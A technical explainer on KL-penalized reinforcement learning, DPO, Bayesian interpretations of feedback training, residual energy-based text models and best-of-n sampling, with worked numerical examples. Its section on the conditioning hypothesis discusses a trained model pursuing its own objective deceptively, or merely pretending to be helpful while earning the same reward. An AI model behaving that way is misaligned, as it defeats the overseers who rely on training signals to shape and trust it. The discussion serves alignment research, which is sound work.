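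| Loop with exact fitting | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Filter at t = 1, any number of rounds | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Tilt at β = 1, five rounds | <0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| Same tilt, two thirds human text, five rounds | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The floor protects the bad answer too, and A keeps 38%. Further rounds barely change the mixture, which settles with D at about 19%.

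Ferbach and colleagues tested the same proportions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they retrained only on generated images that a classifier was confident about, the classes became more and more uneven, although the reward did not explicitly favor any class. With two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward still rose before levelling off. They also prove a bound on the reverse KL to the real data, but it holds only if the share of curated images is below 1/K, where users pick one of K images. For K = 4, the limit is 25%. Their experiment kept one generated image in twenty, and its share of curated images was far above the corresponding 5% limit, so the bound is probably cautious. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task.

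Mukobi and colleagues' penalty works in nearly the same way. Minimizing KL(q‖π) + c · KL(π₀‖π), where q is the distribution of the kept samples and π₀ is the base model, gives the mixture (q + c·π₀)/(1 + c). A coefficient of 2 is equivalent to training on a mixture that is two thirds base-model text. This preserves the base model's variety, whereas human text can also add skills the base model lacked.

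Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, avoid collapse without real data by using several rewards and picking one at random for each selection. They prove that if the rewards favour sufficiently different outputs, the model keeps some probability on each favoured group. On CIFAR-10, the entropy over classes ended at 0.03 nats with one reward, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five, out of a possible 2.30. However, the rewards had to be used about equally often. When one of two rewards was used for only 30% of selections, entropy fell to 0.04, about the same as with a single reward. Outputs that none of the rewards favour still disappear.

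## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and its Bayesian reading

Fine-tuning on selected samples approaches a tilted target in rounds, with a separate fit in each. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty takes much smaller steps, and on average each one moves the model toward the reward-tilted target. A step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the current model, π_θ.
2. Give each text its reward, r(x).
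3. Subtract β · log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)), which charges a text for having become more likely than it was under the base model.
4. Adjust the parameters so that texts with above-average results become more likely and the others less likely.

The third step gives the penalized reward,

R_θ(x) = r(x) − β · log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x))

and its average over the model's samples is the penalized objective J.

### Why each step reduces the reverse KL

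If a reward R does not depend on the model's parameters, the gradient of its expected value is E[R(x) · ∇log π_θ(x)], the policy gradient. Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters increases a quantity fastest. The formula does not require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a program that only returns right or wrong.

The penalized reward does depend on the parameters, through log π_θ, so the product rule adds a term:

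∇J = E[R_θ(x) · ∇log π_θ(x)] + E[∇R_θ(x)]

The extra term equals −β · E[∇log π_θ(x)], and this average is always zero:

E[∇log π_θ(x)] = Σ π_θ(x) · ∇log π_θ(x) = Σ ∇π_θ(x) = ∇ Σ π_θ(x) = ∇1 = 0

Korbak and colleagues use this step in their 2022 paper on distribution matching. It lets a training program treat the penalized reward as a fixed number. For the same reason, subtracting the average reward from every sample leaves the expected update unchanged.

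Because J equals β · log Z − β · KL(π_θ‖p*), the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of the reverse KL. A small enough step along it brings the model closer to p*, and no one needs to know Z. Suppose that training at β = 1 has made the four answers equally likely:

| Answer | π_θ | Reward | Charge | Penalized reward | Relative to average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
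| B | 0.25 | 1 | −0.18 | 1.18 | +0.49 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.25 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.39 | −0.30 | 0.18 |

The next update lowers the probability of D, even though D has the highest reward, because D is already more common than in the target. At the target, all penalized rewards are equal, so every sample's penalized reward equals the average and even a small, unrepresentative batch leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on samples from the target lacks this property, which is why Huang and colleagues found that it drifts.

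### Where the penalty enters the code

Developers can subtract the log-ratio from the reward, as above, or add it to the loss that the software differentiates. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that these are different algorithms. When the log-ratio is in the loss, the software differentiates it only for the texts already drawn. The average of that gradient is E[∇log π_θ], which is zero, so the penalty adds only noise. They trained two models this way on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model became unstable at two of the β values they tried, and the 8-billion-parameter model at all but one.

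GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, usually puts a different formula in the loss. With s for the ratio π₀/π_θ at one token, the formula is s − 1 − log s. Its average is the same reverse KL, with less noise, but its gradient is −E[s · ∇log π_θ]. Weighting by s turns an average over the trained model's tokens into one over the base model's, so this is the gradient of the forward KL from the base model to the trained model, token by token. For answers one token long, the best distribution is then

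π(x) = β · π₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add to one. In the four-answer example at β = 1, D would get 37% instead of 18%. The usual form of GRPO therefore has an optimum of its own, which is not p*. Training with it was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

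### Training without the penalty

With β = 0 there is no tilted target, and when several texts tie for the top score, the final model depends on where training starts, how it samples and when it stops. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists five projects that omit the penalty and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that keep it and also improve substantially. A typical reason for omitting it, given in *DAPO* (2025), is that a model learning long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway.

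*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then continuing from that checkpoint with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the KL to the reference model fell rapidly toward zero, and scores on a mathematics competition levelled off.

The target can't explain that plateau. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the target at β = 0.001 is practically the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. For a problem that the base model solves one time in ten, this target's KL from the base model is only 2.3 nats. Spread over thousands of tokens, that is almost no KL per token, even though the model would be right nearly every time. One likely cause of the plateau is that networks improve through habits that affect the whole text, such as writing longer solutions, and the penalty adds up over every altered token.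 Another likely cause is the form of the penalty, since Skywork used the GRPO formula.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without the penalty easily collapsed and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this, though perhaps only for that kind of problem. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, compares keeping β at zero with lowering it from 0.005 to zero over the first 80 steps. Without a penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20 and final accuracy was about 2% higher.

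Developers of models that use tools have mostly dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert names GLM-5, Kimi K3 and his own team's TMax as examples. In TMax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward. These recipes limit how far the model being trained drifts from the slightly older copy that generated the samples, which is a separate problem from drift away from π₀.

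Even at β = 0, training on the model's own samples seems to keep it near the base model. Lambert cites a study by Shenfeld and colleagues that compared models that had learned a new task equally well. Those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less in KL and forgotten less than those fine-tuned on fixed data. Training on the model's own samples favours solutions near the base model, but it doesn't specify a target distribution like p*.

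### Direct preference optimization: reading the formula backwards

The usual pipeline for learning from human preferences first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then runs reinforcement learning on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merges the two stages. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). In the four-answer example, D's reward is one higher than B's, so people would prefer D to B 73% of the time.

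Solving the target's formula for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log(p*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · log Z

A choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the β · log Z terms cancel. For D and B at β = 1, the log-ratios are 1.26 and 0.26, and their difference is 1, as it should be. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trained model in the target's place. Its implied reward is r̂(x) = β · log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)), and the loss for a pair in which people preferred y to y′ is

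−log σ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) )

Training needs no separate reward model, no estimate of Z and no new samples. At the start every implied reward is zero, so the model gives each answer in a pair an even chance of being preferred. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, scaled by the probability the model gives to the other answer being preferred. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this scaling, the model could degenerate.

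With models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarization and dialogue. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, for any reward consistent with Bradley–Terry choices, some model can represent it in this way, so the inversion loses no generality in principle.

However, a finite set of comparisons can leave much of the distribution undetermined. If people compare only B and D, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not depend on how much probability A and C have. The loss can therefore improve while both B and D become less likely. Lambert describes a common remedy, adding the ordinary training loss on the preferred answers to keep them likely in absolute terms.

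### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues, in the paper on the Bayesian view, interpret the whole procedure as a problem in statistics. Bayes' rule updates a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before some evidence, by multiplying it by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. After rescaling, the result is the posterior. The argument has four steps:

1. The base model π₀ is a prior over texts.
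2. The reward stands for evidence about each text, with likelihood exp(r(x)/β).
3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is p*, and Z is the overall probability of the evidence.
4. Training looks for the model closest to this posterior in reverse KL, which is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute.

At β = 1, with suitable rewards, the objective E[r] − KL(π_θ‖π₀) is the evidence lower bound. It never exceeds the log-probability of the evidence, and the gap between them is KL(π_θ‖p*).

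The Bayesian reading is useful partly because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a trained model performs poorly, the target may have been wrong, or training may not have approximated it well, and these problems need different fixes. The reading also covers methods that change how the base model generates text without training it, since these are other ways to sample from the same posterior.

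### Is the base model a prior?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior gives a degree of belief in each of several rival hypotheses. Texts are not rivals in this sense, because several answers to a request may all be good. The Bayesian reading works if the unknown is which text the base model wrote, given that the text passed some test. Then π₀ is the correct prior by construction. The resulting posterior may not be what developers want, since many prefer some answers for reasons unrelated to how often the base model gives them.

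The reference model may also change during training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that periodically replaces it with the latest trained model. In the Bayesian reading, this uses the posterior as the next prior, which is justified when there is new evidence. Applying the same reward again counts the same evidence twice, so repeated rounds lower the effective β.

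### What is the evidence?

Korbak and colleagues define a yes-or-no variable, O, with P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)), and condition on O = 1. A probability can't exceed one, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the four-answer example meets this condition and leaves the target unchanged. The probability of O = 1 is then 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and C, and 1 for D. If we draw answers from the base model and accept each with its probability of O = 1, we accept about 28% of draws, and the accepted ones follow p* at β = 1.

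When rewards have an upper limit, there is therefore always an event to condition on, but it may be only this artificial coin toss. If r is the log-probability that readers find a text inoffensive, the event is real, and p* is the base model conditioned on inoffensive text. If r counts style violations in a program, exp(r) is not the probability of any real event. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) more carefully calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the target the result of a generalized Bayes update.

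When a reward is learned from pairwise choices under the Bradley–Terry model, r(y) − r(y′) is the log odds that people prefer y to y′. At β = 1, the target therefore multiplies the base model's probability ratio for the two answers by those odds. This corresponds to conditioning on a person picking the answer from a very large set of the base model's answers, with chances proportional to exp(r). Conditioning on winning a single comparison is not quite the same, because it would weight answers by their probability of winning, not their odds.

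This reading requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a single reward per answer. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. Bradley–Terry treats such disagreement as noise around a shared scale. If the annotators actually have different tastes, their pooled choices need not fit the formula even when each person's do, and the learned reward doesn't represent any particular person's log-odds.

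### Does β measure anything?

If the reward is actually a log-probability, the natural value of β is 1. A β of 0.5 would be right for two independent pieces of evidence that happened to agree, and a β of 0.1 for ten. Developers seldom choose β this way. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, rescaled the reward, which removed its original unit.

In the runs that held the KL at a fixed budget, a controller set β. According to Lambert, it raises β when the KL is above the budget and lowers β when the KL is below, by at most 2% per update. The resulting β measures how much reward the last nat of the budget added, not how strongly anyone should believe the feedback. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

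### Does training stop near the posterior?

The optimum of the KL-penalized objective is p*, but this doesn't establish how close training gets to it. Fan states that the equivalence holds for the target and that practical algorithms need not attain it. The evidence so far suggests that many do not. Ziegler and colleagues' runs ended at different KL values with the same β, GRPO's usual penalty has a different optimum, and with β = 0 there is no posterior to approach.

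*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the proof to whole trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through in its environment. The proof's final step sets the trained distribution equal to the posterior, which may be impossible when part of the trajectory depends on chance. Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time, and the agent earns a reward of 1 with a useful page and 0 without. At β = 1, the posterior contains useful pages 73% of the time. Training the agent can't change the search engine's odds, so it can only find the closest distribution in which searches still return useful pages half the time.

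### Is it the reward or the divergence?

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this training. They use a double dissociation, a form of argument from neuropsychology that separates two factors by finding cases where each occurs without the other. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization degenerates, as in the collapses from 2017 to 2021, while Khalifa and colleagues' method, which minimizes the forward KL to a target without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable with those of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the success comes from minimizing the divergence.

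Khalifa and colleagues' method looks like reinforcement learning because its update is a policy gradient with p*(x)/π_θ(x) in place of the reward. But the average of that ratio under the model is Σ π_θ(x) · p*(x)/π_θ(x) = Σ p*(x) = 1 for any parameters, so the method isn't maximizing an expected reward. Because the ratio depends on θ, the gradient of its average has an extra term. That term doesn't vanish here, and the method leaves it out.

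The first half of the argument has weakened since 2022. Reasoning models trained at β = 0 often become much more accurate, although they may lose variety, so maximizing reward without a penalty does not always ruin a model. A defender could plausibly reply that short training, small steps and sampling from the model itself act as an implicit KL penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues' results support this. But almost any successful method could then count as divergence minimization, which makes the claim harder to test. The reward also appears in both halves of the argument, since the target in the second half is itself built from preferences. The argument is better support for describing the method as distribution matching than for concluding that maximizing reward contributes nothing.

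Some alignment researchers reply that the reinforcement learning frame fits what they want. A system that acts in the world should usually take the action that looks best, and there is no benefit in sometimes taking a slightly longer path through a maze instead of the shortest one. If variety matters, the reward should include it, for example by favoring solutions that differ from earlier failed attempts. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical tool that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to remain reliable.

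Defenders of the Bayesian view reply that nobody has a reward good enough to trust on arbitrary text, so training also has to rely on the base model. A Bayesian would keep some prior even with a good reward. The dispute is partly about whether the goal is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution, and the goal may differ between a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that books flights.

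O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu raise a separate objection in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They argue that a popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference neglects exploration, which requires considering how an action affects what the agent will learn. The same gap exists in p*, which treats r as known. Its spread over several answers reflects β and the base model, and it would be no wider if the developers were unsure of the reward. A fuller Bayesian treatment would also keep a distribution over rewards and collect labels where they are most informative.

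### The conditioning hypothesis

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what text the world would produce, and prompting as conditioning that predictor on the prompt having appeared. Its conditioning hypothesis is that reinforcement learning from human feedback also conditions the predictor, on something like "the text is helpful", rather than turning it into an agent that pursues high reward. If this is true, developers can make a model safer by choosing what to condition on. Otherwise, changing the condition may not stop the model from pursuing its own objective, possibly deceptively.

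The equivalence with p* is their main theoretical support. They also note that training starts from a model that is plausibly already a predictor. To keep it a predictor, they suggest a KL penalty, bounded rewards, and rewards equal to the log of the probability a person assigns to the text having some property. Rewards of this last kind would give the evidence a definite meaning.

They see two ways for the hypothesis to fail. Training might start with a model that predicts a helpful agent and then discard everything except the agent's core, since the model no longer needs to predict anyone else. Or an agent with a simple goal, which works out what earns reward, might be easier for a network to encode than a complicated condition. They also count collapse as evidence against the hypothesis, because a model at p* would keep giving equally good answers in their original proportions.

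The hypothesis is uninformative unless the condition is restricted. Almost any trained model can be described as the base model under some condition, because accepting each of the base model's texts x with probability proportional to π_θ(x)/π₀(x) reproduces the trained model's distribution, provided the ratio is bounded. To be useful, the hypothesis needs a natural condition, such as helpfulness, that also predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward in training, so the condition would be uncertain even if the hypothesis were true.

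KL gives a rough idea of how strong the condition is. By the formula for filtering, conditioning the base model on an event with a probability of about one in 500 million gives a KL of 20 nats. But a small KL is not necessarily reassuring. A contributor to the online discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty keeps sentences natural without restraining plans. The arithmetic supports this. If the base model follows a plan once in a thousand texts, following it every time adds at most 6.9 nats, while a slight change of style adds some KL at every token and can easily add more over a long text.

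Since 2023, the case for the hypothesis has weakened for reasoning models and agents, because many developers now train them without the KL penalty that the theoretical argument depends on. The studies that Dymetman cites also suggest that training with right-or-wrong rewards often changes the base model's relative probabilities for correct answers. In the hypothesis's favour, models trained on their own samples stay closer to the base model than those fine-tuned on fixed data. Lambert reports one navigation task in which reinforcement learning raised accuracy under changed rules from 81% to 92%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1%. However, a model that keeps the base model's abilities could be either a conditioned predictor or an agent that uses them, and we can't determine which from KL and accuracy measurements.

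## Residual energy-based language models

Direct preference optimization treats the log-ratio between a trained model and its base model as a reward. Researchers can use the same ratio to correct a base model where its text differs from human text. They freeze the base model and train a second network that reads a whole text and returns one number, the energy E(x). The combined model is

p_E(x) = π₀(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp(−E(x))

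Compared with the base model, the residual model gives higher probability to texts with low energy and lower probability to texts with high energy. It is called "residual" because the energy only has to correct the base model's errors. Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that any energy-based model can be written as a residual model, because adding log π₀(x) to its energy cancels the factor π₀(x).

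The formula is the same as for the target p*, with −E in place of r/β, so Dai and Du treat the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning as a residual energy-based model. In feedback training, developers start with a reward that determines the target, whereas researchers training a residual energy-based model start with human text, sampled from the distribution they want, and look for the tilt that produces that distribution.

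### Learning the energy with a classifier

Fitting E by maximum likelihood would require samples from the combined model at every update. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) considered Gibbs sampling, which redraws one token at a time given all the others. Each redraw would need 50,096 runs of the network, one for every word in their vocabulary.

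Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, needs samples only from the base model. Researchers mix human texts with an equal number of base-model texts and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let p_D again be the distribution of human text, and let s(x) be the classifier's log-odds that x is human. Each text x contributes to the training objective

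p_D(x) · log σ(s(x)) + π₀(x) · log σ(−s(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to s(x) to zero gives

p_D(x) · (1 − σ(s(x))) = π₀(x) · σ(s(x))

and therefore

σ(s(x)) = p_D(x) / (p_D(x) + π₀(x)), or s(x) = log( p_D(x) / π₀(x) )

The first form is Bayes' rule for two equally likely sources. The second shows that the ideal classifier's log-odds equal the log-ratio of the two distributions. If the energy network gives the log-odds as s = −E, then at the optimum π₀(x) · exp(−E(x)) equals p_D(x), so Z is 1.

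A real classifier doesn't reach this optimum, so Z is usually some other number. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) describes general versions of the method that learn log Z as an extra constant during training. In another version, the classifier picks out one human text from several base-model texts. Adding the same constant to every energy doesn't change the classifier's prediction, so training gives no estimate of Z. This version suits models that answer prompts, because each prompt has its own Z.

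The base model's text is useful for training the classifier because it is already close to human text. Dai and Du explain that if the two were easy to separate, the classifier would succeed without learning much about human text.

### Correcting toward human text or toward what raters like

Suppose people give the four answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10. The table compares the reward used so far with the energy that corrects the base model toward these proportions.

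| Answer | Base π₀ | Human text p_D | Chance that it is human | −E | Reward r | Target p* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 47% | −0.11 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% | −0.69 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 67% | +0.69 | 1 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 67% | +0.69 | 2 | 0.18 |

Raters like B and C equally, so the reward tilt leaves B twice as likely as C. The energy reverses the ratio, because the base model gives B more often than people do and C less often. Answer A has the lowest reward, but the energy hardly changes its probability, because people give A almost as often as the base model does. If the base model matched human text perfectly, the ideal energy would be zero for every text, but the reward would tilt the model as before.

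Human text also determines how strong a correction toward it should be. Doubling every energy would raise C to 47%, above its 30% share of human text. With a preference reward, there is no such reference distribution to show whether β is too small.

Multiplying the corrected model by exp(r(x)/β) and normalizing combines the two tilts and gives p_D(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z, the corpus target from an earlier section. Tilting a corpus therefore differs from tilting a model's own samples by the energy term.

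The positive examples determine which kind of tilt the classifier learns. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which adapts a model available only through an online service that returns text. It trains a small language model as the energy, with the service's answers as negatives and better answers as positives. The positives can be reference answers or answers that people or another model chose. With chosen answers, the energy becomes a kind of preference reward. Training doesn't need the service's token probabilities, because log π₀ cancels when the service's own answers are the noise.

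### The 2020 experiments

Deng and colleagues built on earlier uses of the same form, including a 2018 speech-recognition model by Wang and Ou. A longer companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), first tested how well a classifier could recognize text generated by a 203-million-parameter language model. Each passage was 160 tokens long, and only the last 20 or 40 tokens might be generated. A classifier that read each passage in both directions was right 94% of the time on news and on books, so it labeled human text "human" 88 percentage points more often than generated text. Using the base model's own log-probability as the score gave an accuracy of only 51% on news and 57% on books.

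To turn this classifier into a language model with measurable perplexity, they had to estimate log Z. Since Z is the average of exp(−E) over the base model's texts, they drew n texts and computed

T_n = log( (1/n) · Σ exp(−E(xᵢ)) )

On average this is too low, because the logarithm is concave, and for large n the error is about c/n for some constant c. They paired it with a second estimate,

(2n − 1) · T_n − 2(n − 1) · T_{n−1}

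in which the errors add up to about +c/n, so it is too high by roughly the same amount. For large enough n, the two estimates bracket log Z on average. With 100,000 samples, the resulting perplexities were only a few hundredths apart.

The bounds can be close together and still be inaccurate, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Both estimates use the same samples, and if these miss rare texts with very low energy, both can be too low, which makes the model look better than it is. For the last token of a text, they could compute the exact value by trying every word in the vocabulary, and the bounds were close to it.

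The table shows perplexity on unseen news text for 40-token continuations of 120-token openings. The energy models' values are rounded from narrow ranges.

| Model | Parameters | 12-layer version | 24-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 203 million | 17.57 | 14.89 |
| Base model combined with a second model token by token | 406 million | 16.17 | 14.89 |
| Larger ordinary model | 408 million | 15.74 | 13.92 |
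| Base model with an energy that reads left to right | 406 million | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Base model with an energy that reads in both directions | 328 million | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Same, with a larger energy network | 406 million | not tested | 12.4 |

An energy function that processed text left to right did little better than an ordinary language model of the same size. Most of the advantage came from processing text in both directions, which an ordinary model can't do because it has to predict each token before seeing the ones after it. Lowering perplexity from 14.89 to 12.4 raises the log-probability of the real continuation by about 7.3 nats on average, and reduces the forward KL from human text to the model by the same amount.

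To generate text, they drew 10,000 continuations from the base model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E), a form of the resampling covered in the next section. Three crowd workers compared pairs of continuations for each of 333 news openings. The workers preferred the models with bidirectional energies to both the base model and the larger ordinary model in 56% to 60% of cases. They had no clear preference among the left-to-right energy model, the larger ordinary model and the base model, despite the differences in perplexity. They still preferred human text to the best energy model in 55% of cases.

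The ratings and the perplexities are for slightly different models. For the human comparison, the base model chose only among its ten most likely tokens at each step, while the perplexities were computed with every token allowed.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the generated text on a classifier trained on output from other language models. The classifier mistook 18% of the base model's continuations for human text, and 32% of the energy model's. The correction worked on a detector it had not trained against, but the classifier still recognized about two thirds of the text. If the generated text had matched human text perfectly, the classifier would have done no better than chance.

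### The energy as a score on its own

The learned energy was unreliable without the base model. Bakhtin and colleagues found that random text received lower energies than real text, and that replacing words or swapping adjacent words in a real passage also lowered its energy. The training set contained only human text and samples from language models, so training did not constrain the energy of random text. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the regularities of generated text, which are simpler than those of human writing.

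Multiplying by π₀ largely fixes this, because the base model gives scrambled text a very low probability. But it means that resampling mostly removes the base model's worst output. For example, the continuations with the highest energies usually contained repeated phrases.

### Why few developers generated text this way

Generating 10,000 candidates for every 40 tokens takes a lot of compute, and the number of candidates needed grows quickly with length. If the combined model's own texts have about the same average energy as human text, its KL divergence from the base model is also about 7.3 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis's result then implies that sampling from it takes about 1,500 draws, so 10,000 is a reasonable number. At the same rate per token, a 400-token text would have a KL of 73 nats and need more than 10³¹ draws.

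Generating one token at a time takes no less computation, because it requires averaging over possible continuations at every step. Deng and colleagues tried this for a few examples, sampling 10,000 continuations for each of 128 candidate words, or 1.28 million continuations per token. Because the normalizing constant Z is unknown, even estimating the probability of a given answer takes many samples.

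Residual energy-based models are little used, and a shrinking gap between generated and human text doesn't seem to be the reason. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of GPT-2 models from human text, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% as the models grew from 137 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with sampling restricted to likely tokens. Dai and Du point out that reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning methods do the computation for fitting a tilt during training, so the finished model can generate text with no more computation than usual.

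Energies remained useful for ranking a fixed set of candidates, where Z cancels. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) covers their use in speech recognition, and *Entriever* (2025) scores how well a set of background knowledge passages, taken together, suits a conversation.

### Energies in later language models

Researchers returned to the residual form for generation in diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. At each step, the model predicts all the missing tokens independently, so neighbouring tokens may not fit together. In *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024) draw several complete guesses at a step and choose one according to its energy.

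They obtained the energy in two ways. The first was noise-contrastive estimation with the diffusion model's guesses as the noise, and it lowered perplexity on web text from 23.8 to 21.5. The second used an existing left-to-right language model and set −E to the log of the ratio of its probability to the diffusion model's, with no further training. The best version of this reached 17.58, close to the left-to-right model's own 17.56, as expected, because that model was the target of the correction.

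Correcting each step separately probably keeps the KL at each one small enough for a few candidates to help. Choosing between two candidates, and only in the first fifth of the process, gave the best quality for a given amount of time. The method was 1.3 times as fast as ordinary diffusion at equal quality, but it made the output somewhat less varied. With 2,048 steps and the correction applied throughout, the entropy of generated text fell from 7.5 to 6.9, compared with 7.7 for human text. These models were about as large as the smallest GPT-2.

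Other recent designs use an energy but drop the frozen base model. *NRGPT* (2025) rebuilds a GPT-style network so that it finds each next token by moving downhill on an energy. *OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the energy to adjust an internal state before an ordinary output layer predicts the next token, so it never needs a normalizing constant Z over whole texts. Training minimizes the usual next-token loss, so this energy isn't a log-ratio between human and generated text and doesn't define a tilted target.

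Pu and colleagues trained models of up to about a billion parameters, which predicted unseen text better than GPT-style models trained on the same number of tokens. The advantage grew with model size and training data. But each prediction takes an extra forward and backward pass through the network to adjust the internal state, so the comparison doesn't show that the design is better for the same amount of computation.

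## Sampling from the target without training

Deng and colleagues used their energy model to choose among many base-model drafts, and the same method works for any reward. The base model's parameters stay fixed, so a developer can change the reward or β at any time. The computation moves from training to use, because each answer requires several drafts.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method that samples exactly from p* has three steps:

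1. Draw an answer x from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward.
3. If the answer fails, start again.

The chance of drawing and accepting x is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), so the accepted answers follow p*. In the four-answer example at β = 1, this is the accept-or-reject test from the Bayesian reading, which accepts about 28% of draws. The average number of draws per accepted answer is one divided by the acceptance rate, or 3.5. It rises to 8.3 at β = 0.5 and approaches 20, the average number of draws needed to get a D, as β approaches zero.

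With a pass-or-fail checker, rejection sampling takes exactly exp(KL(p*‖π₀)) draws per answer on average, and with an exponential tilt it takes more. A target 20 nats from the base model requires an average of at least about 485 million draws per answer. The method also requires the maximum reward, r_max, which is unknown for many learned reward models. If the developer sets r_max too high, the sampler uses more draws than necessary. If it is too low, all answers with rewards above it get the same acceptance probability, and the sampler draws from the target for a reward capped at r_max.

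The only drawback of rejection sampling is that it can be slow. Accepted answers are independent draws from the target, so repeated requests with the same prompt give answers as varied as the target's. The wait for an accepted answer has no upper limit, and it is longest for prompts where good answers are rare.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n answers from the base model, with n fixed in advance, and returns the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of returning each answer. The best of n draws has a reward of at most r(x) only if all n draws do. Let F(x) be the chance that one draw scores at most r(x), and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly less. When no two answers have the same reward, the probability of returning x is F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ. In the example B and C tie,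 so the formula gives their combined probability, which at n = 2 is 0.95² − 0.50² ≈ 0.65. Breaking ties at random keeps B twice as likely as C.

The table compares best-of-n with the exact tilt that has the same expected reward.

| Sampler | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Exact tilt, β ≈ 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
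| Best-of-20 | <0.01 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| Exact tilt, β ≈ 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.64 | 1.54 |

Best-of-n moves slightly further from the base model for the same reward. Its responses to a given prompt become less varied as n grows, and at n = 20 nearly two thirds of requests return D.

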